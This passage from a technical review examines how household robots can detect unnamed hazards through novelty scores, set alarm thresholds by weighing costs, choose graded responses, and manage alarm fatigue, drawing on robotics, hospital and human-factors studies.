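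Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) test unusualness more directly in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. They ran two anomaly detectors on 74,909 alerts that analysts had already judged, about half of which were real threats. When the detectors were given the category that the security software had assigned to each alert, at most 4% of the alerts they ranked as most unusual were harmless. Without the category, 87–88% were harmless, and the AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.43 were worse than guessing. The category alone had an AUROC of 0.995, so nearly all of the useful information was in a label that already described the kind of threat.

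Researchers still make the mistake that Axelsson described. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 10% ignored the base rate when interpreting their results. In their example, a detector catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate, but with 100 harmless events for every attack, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. Broad rules cause a similar problem in practice. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules matching general characteristics, which people write to try to catch more attacks, significantly increased analysts' workload.

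Some security systems now use anomalies as one piece of evidence instead of as alarms. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that starts from incidents other tools have already marked as important, then gathers evidence for and against an attack. Unusual behaviour can strengthen or weaken its conclusion but doesn't decide it. Customers graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. That figure covers only the alerts they chose to grade, and the agent benefits from a much higher base rate of real attacks because it examines only incidents that are already suspicious. A typical investigation takes 28 minutes, which is too long for a robot that has to respond to a toddler reaching for a leaking battery.

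## Setting the alarm threshold and the robot's response

An alarm that is correct only 1 time in 1,000 can still be worth acting on if the action has very little downside. Builders therefore have to choose the threshold and the response together.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability of a hazard, given the detector's score. Let F be the cost of a needless response and M the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that a response would have prevented. Responding wastes F with probability 1 − p, while carrying on loses M with probability p. The robot should respond when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

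p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds of a hazard. With a perfect novelty detector in the example home, the odds after an alarm are about 1 to 1,000, so a response is justified only if a miss does at least 1,000 times as much harm as a needless response.

The harm from a missed hazard and the burden of responding to an alarm need the same unit, such as the family's time. Suppose the average missed hazard does harm equivalent to losing ten hours, or 36,000 seconds. For example, it might carry a 1% chance of an injury that the family would give up 1,000 hours to prevent. An alarm then justifies a response that takes up to 36 seconds. A two-second pause is justified, but a halt and a five-minute call to the owner are not. Over a year, the calls would take about 300 hours and prevent harm equivalent to about 37 hours. The call would be justified if the harm from the average miss were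 equivalent to more than 83 hours, and the parents of a toddler might well put it that high.

### The case for tolerating false alarms

The best argument for accepting many false alarms comes from Randolph Nesse, a researcher in evolutionary medicine. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers an animal that hears a noise and may need to flee from a lion. Fleeing costs 100 calories, and failing to flee from a real lion costs 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. Nesse concludes that 99% of these responses will be false alarms, and that this is normal. (Strictly, the 99% applies to the faintest noises worth fleeing from, since louder ones are more likely to be lions.)

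Engineers apply the same reasoning to smoke alarms, deliberately setting them to go off "too often" because missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm over burnt toast (Johnson et al., 2013).

The principle assumes complete protection, so whether it justifies a two-second pause depends on how much of the harm the pause prevents. *What's Your Law?* (Nesse, 2004) gives an earlier, more general rule that a defence is worthwhile when its drawbacks are smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If a response prevents only a fraction e of the harm, eM replaces M in the cost rule. A robot that freezes for two seconds and then carries on might prevent 1% of the harm, which would make the pause worth only 0.36 seconds of delay. If the robot uses those two seconds to look again, and so prevents 20% of the harm, the pause is worth 7.2 seconds.

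Even when the perfect detector raises no alarm, the chance of a hazard is about 1 in 9,000, so a fully effective response that takes less than 4 seconds is worth making in every episode. The alarm changes the right decision only for fully effective responses that take between 4 and 36 seconds. The real detector makes mistakes about novelty, which narrows that range to about 5 to 24 seconds. For a second look that prevents a fifth of the harm, the perfect detector's range is 0.8 to 7.2 seconds, so spending two seconds on it is worthwhile only after an alarm.

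The principle also requires alarms to remain effective after many false ones. A robot's automatic pauses do, but an owner who has answered hundreds of needless calls may ignore the next one. Nesse's argument therefore supports frequent automatic precautions much better than frequent calls for help.

### A graded response

For defences that vary in strength, Nesse's rule is to increase the response until the downsides of any further increase would outweigh the harm it prevents. A household robot could increase its response in steps. The downsides listed below are rough guesses.

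| Step | Cost | What it protects against | When it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A few seconds | Collisions | Food is burning and the robot is about to turn off the stove |
| Look again from another angle | 2 to 10 seconds | Mistakes caused by reflections, shadows and blocked views | The toddler is already reaching for the object |
| Keep away from the object | One part of the task | Dropping it, breaking it or spreading a leak | The object is a cloth on a lit burner |
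| Ask a person | Several minutes of their time | Dangers the robot can't judge, such as an unmarked bottle | Nobody answers in time |
| Stop | The whole task, plus a restart | Harm from the robot's own movements | The robot is holding a pan of hot oil |

Slowing down has little downside and makes the later steps more effective. The arm in the earlier example moved at 0.5 metres per second and needed 25 cm to detect a problem and stop. At half that speed, with the same braking force, it needs only 10 cm.

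A second look takes time that the robot may not have. *The “Clinician's illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* retells another of Nesse's examples, in which an impala hears a sound too loud to be a mouse but not clearly a lion. According to the article, investigating first would be sensible if the impala had time, but the delay is itself a risk. A robot can reduce the delay by checking only the suspicious area. Ferreira and colleagues describe systems that switch to a higher-resolution sensor for the part of the scene where the model is uncertain.

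A second look justifies calling the owner only if it reveals something about danger. Even if it corrected every mistake the real detector made about novelty, precision would only reach the perfect detector's 1 in 1,000, and the five-minute call would still fail the cost rule.

Keeping away from an unfamiliar object is often a good compromise. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a home robot could decline to handle such objects rather than risk dropping them. In the example home, the robot could leave the leaking battery alone and finish loading the dishwasher. This prevents the robot from spreading the leak but does nothing to keep the toddler away from it.

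When a robot asks a person for help, it shifts the burden to them. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot safety methods, recommends measuring how often a robot stops or asks for help alongside how often it succeeds. Otherwise, a robot could achieve an excellent success rate by constantly interrupting its owner. Ferreira and colleagues add that handing control to a person can be hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction.

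### When stopping is dangerous

Many safety systems treat stopping as the safest response. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that work alongside people. A "warning" reading slows the robot, a "danger" reading triggers a protective stop, and an "emergency" reading triggers an emergency stop. Its developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the robot continues without restriction only when the monitor rates the risk as safe. The proof covers how the monitor responds to its own ratings, but it can't establish that a rating is right or that stopping will reduce the danger.

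Ferreira and colleagues point out that an emergency stop may be unsafe for a self-driving car on a highway. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that responds to an unreliable object detector by landing on a busy road. A household robot could freeze in a doorway during a fire, or stop with a hot pan within the toddler's reach.

A safer fallback would be for the robot to put whatever it is holding out of reach and turn off any appliance it has turned on before stopping. But that is itself a task, and it requires the robot to recognise a safe surface. Ferreira and colleagues note that simple backup controllers are hard to design because many robots can't interpret their surroundings without the same kind of learned model that may have just failed.

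Timing needs as much care as the choice of response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that builders specify a threshold, a required response, a deadline and a responsible person or system for every condition a robot monitors. For the leaking battery, the entry might require the arm to move away within half a second and an adult to confirm within ten minutes that the battery is gone. If no adult replies, the robot needs another instruction, such as to call a second person.

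### Judging the whole robot

Sinha and colleagues argue that builders should judge detectors by how reliably the whole robot behaves in unfamiliar conditions. A robot always has to do something next, so they recommend designing the detector, the decision-making system and the fallback together. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that, for robot arms, the value of a given moment in a task can depend on whether the robot continues, tries to recover, or stops and starts again. An alarm that comes too late for a recovery may still be early enough for a restart to save time.

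*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for evaluating a monitor. Safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful work that the system loses.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a vision system for landing aircraft. Without monitoring, about 20% of images caused errors. Three monitors checked for unsuitable operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and likely model errors. Together they correctly rejected about half of the error sources, with an availability cost of about 0.3. The novelty monitor had a relatively low availability cost on the original images. On deliberately corrupted images it still removed much of the hazard, but it reacted to most kinds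 of corruption and lost that advantage.

To apply this to a home, builders could run the same simulated episodes with and without the detector, as Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers have done for self-driving cars. They should count any harm caused by the fallback against the detector. If the robot avoids two leaks but burns someone by stopping with a hot pan, the detector may make the home less safe overall, even if all three alarms were correct.

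### Calibrating on normal runs

The cost rule needs the probability of a hazard at each score, which nobody knows for unnamed hazards. Builders usually set the threshold from normal runs instead, using conformal prediction. These methods turn past scores into thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. FAIL-Detect, a failure detector developed by Xu and colleagues, sets its threshold this way.

1. Record successful runs of a task, compute the novelty score at every moment, and split the runs into two groups.
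2. Average the first group's scores at each moment t to get a typical curve μ(t). Use the same group to choose s(t), which says how much scores normally vary at that moment.
3. For each run in the second group, find the largest value of (score − μ(t)) / s(t). This measures how far above the typical curve the run ever went.
4. Choose a false-alarm rate α, and let h be a value that a share 1 − α of those largest deviations do not exceed.
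5. Raise an alarm whenever a new run's score passes μ(t) + h × s(t).

Step 3 takes the largest deviation in each run, so the guarantee covers the whole episode. Suppose the second group has 19 runs and h is the largest of their deviations. A new successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, so the chance that it has the largest deviation and raises a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%.

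This argument cannot guarantee a rate as low as 5% with fewer than 19 runs. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5%, but several of their hardware tests used only 12 to 18 runs for this step. In the example home, a 5% rate would still allow five false alarms a day. To guarantee no more than one a week on average, the builder would need at least 699 harmless episodes for step 3, or about a week of recording. That guarantee would still be only approximate, because household episodes are not independent.

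The guarantee also doesn't limit how many hazards the detector misses. A detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it, and so does one that raises an alarm at random in 5% of episodes.

FAIL-Detect detects task failure much better than chance. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it flags and the share of successes it does not flag, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat high because they use the best-performing score in each test, which a builder would not know in advance. Xu and colleagues also found that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the camera images. A detector that relies on such a score could easily miss a leak on the counter.

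### Requiring two signs of trouble

FIPER, a failure predictor by Römer and colleagues, combines two scores to reduce false alarms. For the novelty score, a small network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar observations. It copies them badly on unfamiliar ones, so a larger error indicates greater novelty. The second score measures disagreement among the robot's proposed actions. FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only when both totals are high.

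Römer and colleagues compared this rule with an alarm that sounds when either score is high, using three kinds of threshold. The table shows their averages over five tasks and the likelihood ratios calculated from those averages.

| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | One constant value | 59% | 13% | 4.5 |
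| Both scores are high | A band like FAIL-Detect's | 72% | 16% | 4.5 |
| Both scores are high | A separate quantile at each moment | 91% | 35% | 2.6 |
| Either score is high | One constant value | 93% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Either score is high | A band like FAIL-Detect's | 98% | 82% | 1.2 |
| Either score is high | A separate quantile at each moment | 100% | 95% | 1.1 |

Römer and colleagues preferred the version in the third row because it predicted failures early and had a balanced accuracy of 78%. But its threshold does not guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate over a whole episode, since every moment brings another chance of a false alarm. The thresholds in the first two rows do guarantee one, with targets between 1% and 10%. The actual rates were higher, probably in part because some of the successful test runs were in deliberately changed scenes. The real-robot tests also had only ten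 calibration runs each, and the researchers used the same runs for training and calibration, which the proof of the guarantee does not strictly allow.

Römer and colleagues suggest that the "either" rule may be preferable when a failure could endanger people. By the cost rule, that makes sense only if the robot's response has very little downside, because an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 is almost no evidence of a failure.

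Requiring both signs causes a different problem for unnamed hazards, because the second score filters out novelty that doesn't disturb the task, including some that is dangerous. If a leaking battery doesn't make the robot's plans less certain, FIPER raises no alarm, however unfamiliar the battery looks.

### Trying to limit missed hazards

To guarantee a low miss rate, a builder has to calibrate the alarm threshold on dangerous situations. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that keeps the share of unsafe situations that trigger no alert below a chosen ε, using as few as 1/ε examples. Limiting misses to 10% would therefore require about ten recorded hazards. At the example home's assumed rate, ten unnamed hazards would take about 500 days to appear.

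*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers a similar guarantee, where a miss means the system raises no alert when a person would have. Lowering the permitted miss rate can increase false alarms. Both guarantees also require new dangers to be statistically similar to the recorded ones, so ten examples of spills and sharp objects do not limit the chance of missing a leaking battery.

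Even a carefully calibrated detector can become less accurate when the task changes. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested several novelty scores with conformal thresholds on familiar and unseen tasks. For OpenVLA, the balanced accuracy of Mahalanobis distance fell from 67.0% on familiar tasks to 51.3% on unseen ones, and that of FAIL-Detect's main score fell from 65.8% to 54.5%. Random guessing would score 50%, so little useful signal remained. With a different robot model and benchmark, however, FAIL-Detect's score did slightly better on unseen tasks than on familiar ones.

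### Refitting the detector to one household

Sinha and colleagues point out that every home differs from the conditions in which engineers developed the robot, if only because families own different clothes and pans. Such differences can cause false alarms. In Xu and colleagues' hardware tests, some scores flagged nearly every successful run when the researchers crumpled the towel that a robot had to fold and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or gave a robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one to wipe up a spill. Recalibrating the thresholds on successful runs from the new setting improved the results, though each of these tests had only 20 runs.

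A family could do the same by letting the robot record its first few weeks at home. The builder could then add those episodes to the reference data, recalibrate the threshold, or both. Either change reduces false alarms, but can also make the detector miss any hazard that was there throughout, like the medicine on the coffee table.

Whether refitting improves precision depends on which new things become familiar. The table shows two possible results for a perfect novelty detector in the example home.

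| | Harmless episodes with something new | Hazardous episodes with something new | Alarms a day | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refitting | 10% | 50% | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Most hazards are sudden | 2% | 20% | 2 | 1 in 500 |
| Most hazards stay in place | 2% | 10% | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, the family gets a fifth as many alarms, but the detector also catches a fifth as many hazards, so an alarm is no more likely to signal a real hazard than before. A builder who measures only false alarms would still count this as a clear improvement.

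Regular refitting can also hide a hazard that grows slowly. Suppose a battery swells by one millimetre a week, and the detector raises an alarm when an object differs from its reference by three millimetres. With fixed reference data, the alarm sounds in the third or fourth week. If the robot adds each week's images to its reference data, the battery never differs from its most recent reference by more than about a millimetre, so the alarm never sounds.

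One partial remedy is to keep the original reference data and compare it with the refitted version once a month. The robot could then show an adult a short list of things that have become normal, such as a swollen battery or a medicine bottle now kept on the coffee table. If the bottle was already there on the first day, it won't appear on the list. The robot might still detect it using reference data from other homes, unless many of those families also keep medicine on the coffee table.

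## Keeping people responsive when most alarms are false

Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to alarms after many false or unimportant ones. It seems almost certain to occur in a home where only 1 alarm in 1,000 or 1,500 is true, but the evidence is mixed and comes mostly from hospitals and laboratories.

### Who answers, and how quickly

Residents can do the most, because they can move a bottle or carry a leaking battery outside, but they may be asleep or in the shower. A carer or a parent at work gets a message on a phone and can ring someone nearer. A remote operator watching several robots can look through their cameras and stop or steer them, but can't remove a hazard the robot is unable to handle.

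The people who answer these alarms are too slow to prevent an imminent accident. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026), one group of intensive-care nurses in Istanbul initially took an average of 13 seconds to respond to the most urgent alarms and about 36 seconds for medium-priority ones. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), remote operators who were already supervising a robot took 11 to 14 seconds on average to get it exploring properly again after an alert. A toddler can grab a knife in about a second, so calling a person helps only with hazards that don't need an immediate response, such as medicine on a low table.

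An AI model doesn't tire of alarms, so a builder might have one screen them before they reach a person. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated benchmark of household assistance, tested six models on six alarms for real hazards and eight that were benign or faulty. Five models intervened in all six real cases, but also in five to eight of the benign or faulty ones. The sixth, Gemma 4 31B, intervened in only one benign or faulty case but missed two real hazards.

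### What hospital studies have measured

The best-known count of monitor alarms comes from Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. Of these, 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that had signalled one of six abnormal heart rhythms and found 88.8% of them false. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. One patient, whose heart gave a weak electrical signal in most of the leads, supplied 45% of the checked alarms, so the overall figure might be quite different in another month.

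Even when an alarm was true, the patient rarely needed treatment. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device corrected each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, but all 12 were life-threatening.

An intensive-care bed produces about 13 times as many alarms as the example home's real detector. But about one in nine of the alarms Drew and colleagues checked was true, so a nurse sees real emergencies far more often than the family would.

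Drew and colleagues counted alarms, not responses, so their figures don't show that nurses had stopped responding. Much of the later research doesn't show this directly either. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue and 27 ways of measuring it. Sixteen of those measures were questionnaires or survey scales, but a nurse who reports feeling worn down by alarms may still respond to every one. Only two studies used laboratory experiments.

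Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, observed staff in two units of an Israeli hospital. Staff visibly reacted to 65% of monitor alarms in the children's unit and 50% in the adult unit. The researchers counted even a glance towards the monitor as a reaction and excluded alarms that seemed irrelevant. The hospital then trained nurses to set alarm limits, a job previously reserved for doctors. Afterwards the rates were 69% and 50%. Most nurses reported more confidence in setting limits, and staff expressed more trust in the alarms, so questionnaires alone could have made the change look like a success. The low rates don't prove fatigue, since some staff may have been busy with another patient.

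Topçu and colleagues got a larger effect from a laminated card hung beneath each monitor, which reminded nurses to check the settings and identify the type of alarm. After 15 days, the 62 nurses in the unit with the card responded 15–23% faster, while response times among 53 nurses in other units barely changed. But the researchers did not assign units at random. Several of the comparison group's averages and standard deviations were also identical before and after, which is surprising for two separate days of observation. The nurses with the card had reported little fatigue to begin with, going from 69 to 75 on a scale from 0 to 84 where higher scores mean less fatigue.

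It is also unclear whether such improvements last. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found that benefits varied between studies and found little direct evidence on whether staff became better at watching patients.

Alarms can do harm even when people answer them. According to *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, earlier research found that 75–79% of intensive-care nurses had stress and sleep problems related to alarms. A family living with a robot doesn't get the break from alarms that nurses get when a shift ends.

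### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

Experiments that control how often an alarm is true often find a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond slowly, or not at all, to alarms that have frequently been false. Breznitz wrote about this effect in 1984.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms (probability matching). The rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

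Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random 25% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), compared with 75% for a person who ignores them all. Ignoring every alarm is better by this count, but the count treats a miss as no worse than a needless response.

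Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarm reliability. In their first experiment, 56 students controlled quality in a simulated chemical plant. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the student, and the students had no way to check them. By the second half, students answered about 16% of alarms if only 10% were true, and almost all if at least 70% were true.

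The average response rates looked like probability matching, but individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Manzey and colleagues point out that ignoring such alarms was rational, because the experiment penalised ignoring a true alarm and answering a false one equally. Apparent fatigue may therefore be a sensible reaction to an unreliable alarm. If so, better precision would probably help more than reminders and training.

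These experiments did not test alarms that are true as rarely as those in the example home. There, a perfect novelty detector gives the family about 3,650 alarms a year, of which 1 in 1,000 is true. If the family answered alarms at that same rate, it would answer about four a year, and a true one about once every 270 years. If it instead answered 16%, like the students with the least reliable alarms, it would act on only 8% of hazards (0.5 × 0.16), because the detector catches 50% of them.

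False alarms can make people slower than having no alarm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching for a gauge to leave its safe range. The gauge did so in 40 of the 80 trials. Three of the four groups had a spoken alert.

| Alert | Failures announced | Alerts that were true | Average time to report a failure |
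|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None given | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 1.91 s |

The alert prone to false alarms sounded for every failure, and more than half of its alerts were true. Yet students who had it took more than twice as long as students with no alert to report a failure. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true alerts, so they were probably checking the gauge first. They also followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect alert, even when no alert had sounded, which suggests that they had also stopped trusting the absence of an alert. The groups had only about eight students each, and failures were far more common than hazards would be in a home.

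### When false alarms did not reduce responses

Frequent false alarms don't always make people less responsive. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 alerts from actual operations, each warning that aircraft might come too close together. Although 47% were false, facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, presumably because they were already watching the aircraft on radar.

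Results from driving studies are mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds whether or not they were reliable. The paper also cites some simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which they made little difference.

The later experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest one reason for the disagreement. The researchers let 80 other students check the underlying data before responding to an alarm. Each check took about eight seconds and interrupted their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, the students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. When a check took about 14 seconds, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. However, checking left less time for the other task, and in a further experiment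 workload affected how students responded to alarms.

Unlike air traffic controllers, who can check an alert against the radar, a parent upstairs can't see the kitchen counter to check a robot's alert. People are therefore likely to respond much less reliably to an alarm that only announces "something unusual" than to one that comes with a way to check it.

### Studies of robots that ask for help

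Jiang and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of robot alerts. In three ten-minute sessions, twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking the labels it gave to objects. One session had no alerts. In another, the robot called for help whenever it stalled or stopped covering new ground. In the third, it used a learned policy that based calls on whether the robot was likely to recover alone and whether a person's help was likely to be useful.

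The learned policy reduced the average number of alerts per session from 17.0 to 10.7 and raised the share that led to a useful intervention from 47% to 63%. Participants rated their workload at 52 without alerts, 44 with the simple alerts and 39 with the learned ones. So even alerts that were often unhelpful made the job easier, because participants would otherwise have had to watch the robot constantly. But a family doesn't want to supervise its robot at all, so each alarm adds to its work.

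This method would be hard to copy for unnamed hazards. The policy learned from whether the robot covered more ground after a person helped, which is clear within seconds. A household detector would raise a true alarm only a few times a year, and the family might never know what the alarm had prevented.

Longer studies are missing even where robots already work among people. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) notes that nobody appears to have measured how a fleet's requests are spread across busy and quiet periods. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged home robot that checks on an older adult when it detects a possible emergency. The person has 60 seconds to say "okay" or press a button before the robot enters emergency mode. Dozing in a chair can trigger a check, and a sleeping person may not answer it. The researchers did not test how often this would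 happen in everyday life.

No published study appears to have followed a family through months of robot alarms. We therefore don't know whether the hospital findings apply to homes, and families could respond better or worse than hospital staff. Parents care more about their own toddler than students in an experiment care about a simulated chemical plant, but parents can also switch the detector off.

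### Delays, grouping, urgency and reasons

**Delays** remove alarms that end on their own. Drew and colleagues found that 80% of the cardiac units' alarms for signs of poor blood supply to the heart ended within 30 seconds, and 91% within a minute. They counted these alarms from recordings and did not test delays, which would also postpone the response to a real emergency. In the example home, a short delay could remove alarms caused by reflections and passing shadows. If it removed every false detection of novelty, the daily total would fall from 14 to between eight and nine. It would not remove the alarm for the balloon, which would still be there a minute later.

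**Grouping** repeated alarms about the same condition helps with the balloon. One patient in Drew and colleagues' study had a persistent irregular heartbeat that the staff presumably knew about, but the monitor raised 15,296 alarms for it. Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm only when such a rhythm starts or stops. Once a person acknowledges a condition, the robot in *From Companion to Guardian* similarly suppresses alarms about it until it clears. A household robot could ask about a balloon once and then stay quiet. But if the balloon bursts, the pieces are a choking hazard, so the robot would need to treat a change in an acknowledged object as a new event.

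**Ranking alarms by urgency** lets people answer the worst ones first. The nurses in Istanbul responded about three times as fast to the most urgent alarms as to the least urgent ones. Ranking fails if too many alarms get the top rank, and Hills, in a thesis on industrial alarms, found that plants gave high priority to five or six times the recommended share of alarms. A novelty score is also a poor basis for ranking, because it doesn't measure danger.

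**Stating the reason** has the best experimental support, if people can check the reason. The robot could send a photograph with the unfamiliar object outlined. If each check took 8 to 14 seconds, as in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 14 alarms would take two or three minutes a day. Under the cost rule, a person can spend about 24 seconds on each of the real detector's alarms if the response prevents all the harm, so a 14-second check is worthwhile if it prevents at least about 60% of the harm. But the students' checks in the experiments always gave the right answer, whereas a photograph can't show whether a pan is hot. Finding and unlocking a phone would also add time to each check.

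### An alarm budget for the example home

Industrial plants limit how many alarms each operator gets. Emerson, which makes control systems, reports that the main industry guides treat an average of 12 an hour as the most one person can manage. Process Engineering's *Less equals more plant safety and efficiency* gives a stricter limit of six an hour. The guides' targets come largely from companies' practical experience, not from experiments. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, describes an "alarm flood" as a rate too high for an operator to manage effectively, and gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example.

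Too many alarms can have severe consequences. HPOG describes a 1998 explosion at an Australian gas plant that killed two people. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which arrived 300 to 400 times a day, or about 13 to 17 times an hour. That rate is only slightly above the higher limit.

At 10 to 14 alarms a day, the example home is far below either limit, but a family needs a much lower one, perhaps one interruption a day or one a week. An industrial alarm is supposed to require the operator to act, and almost none of the home's alarms do. An industrial operator is also on duty when an alarm sounds, while a parent may be bathing a toddler.

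A smaller alarm budget also reduces the number of true alarms if the robot can't tell which alarms matter. At a precision of 1 in 1,500, one alarm a day means one true alarm about every four years, and one a week means one about every 29 years. Even with a perfect novelty detector, the figures are about three years and 19 years. The smaller budget would protect the family's attention, but it would discard nearly all the true warnings.

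A remote operator could take the alarms instead. An operator handling six alarms an hour could cover about ten homes with 14 alarms a day each, if the alarms came evenly through the day and night. If half of them came in the same three hours every evening, the operator could cover only two homes. Each alarm would also have to be quick to assess, since six five-minute calls would take up half of every hour. An operator who handled six alarms an hour for eight hours a day would see a true alarm about once every 31 shifts.

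## Adding a danger check after the novelty alarm

A novelty score can't distinguish a harmless balloon from a leaking battery. Language models and vision-language models learn much of the knowledge needed to do so from their training data, so some researchers have added one as a second stage. A fast novelty score runs continuously, and when it raises an alarm, a slower model assesses whether the new thing is dangerous. It makes sense to keep this assessment separate from the robot's controller, since Chang and colleagues found that models often carry out instructions that they label risky when asked to assess them.

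### A slow stage, then a fast one

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, tested the slow half by itself. They wanted to catch ordinary things in confusing combinations, such as a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, an example that had caused trouble for real Tesla cars. In a driving simulator, an object detector turned each camera image into a written list of objects and their locations. Twice a second, a language model checked the list step by step for anything that might make the car behave unsafely.

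The monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies, compared with 48% for Mahalanobis distance and 30% for a score based on the object detector's uncertainty. But those two methods had stricter thresholds, set to raise an alarm on only 5% of observations from normal drives. The language model raised a false alarm on 22% of the observations with no anomaly in view. At two observations a second, that is a false alarm every two or three seconds.

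Many of the monitor's errors came from mistakes in the written descriptions. For example, the object detector sometimes detected billboards that did not exist. When the simulator supplied correct descriptions, the monitor caught every anomaly, and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

The monitor flagged only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while the uncertainty score flagged 80% at a similar false-alarm rate. A builder who adds a language model therefore still needs the older scores to catch these mistakes.

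Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, added the fast half. Their system, AESOP, converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compares the current embedding e with the embeddings e_i of past normal observations:

s(e) = −max_i (e · e_i) / (‖e‖ ‖e_i‖)

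The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The score is therefore low if the robot has seen a similar scene before. An alarm sounds when the score is higher than 95% of the scores from normal operation. A larger language model then decides whether the robot should continue or switch to one of several recovery plans.

The larger model needs time to answer. Computing an embedding took about 0.03 seconds on the drone's onboard computer, while a step-by-step answer from GPT-4 over the internet took 19 seconds on average. AESOP plans for this delay. The drone always keeps a recovery route to at least one safe place, and when it has several routes, they all begin with the same stretch. After an alarm, the drone flies that stretch while it waits for the answer. Sinha and colleagues proved that if the answer arrives within the time allowed,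 the drone can still reach whichever of those places the model picks. A kitchen robot might similarly hold a plate over the counter while it waits, where it can either put the plate down or continue to the dishwasher.

In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the chosen place, while a planner that ignored the delay reached it 23% of the time. But the simulated planner allowed only 1.5 seconds for an answer, far less than the 19 seconds measured on the hardware.

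A separate test of the danger check used written descriptions of unusual things an air taxi might meet. For example, a fighter jet called for a recovery plan, but a plane on a known flight path did not. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it chose recovery for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. When it answered at once, the rates were 65% and 6%. Llama 2 7B, a small model, had rates of 52% and 46%, which is close to guessing. These results are useful because they cover only unusual scenes, which are what a novelty alarm passes on. However, the models never had to find the danger in an image.

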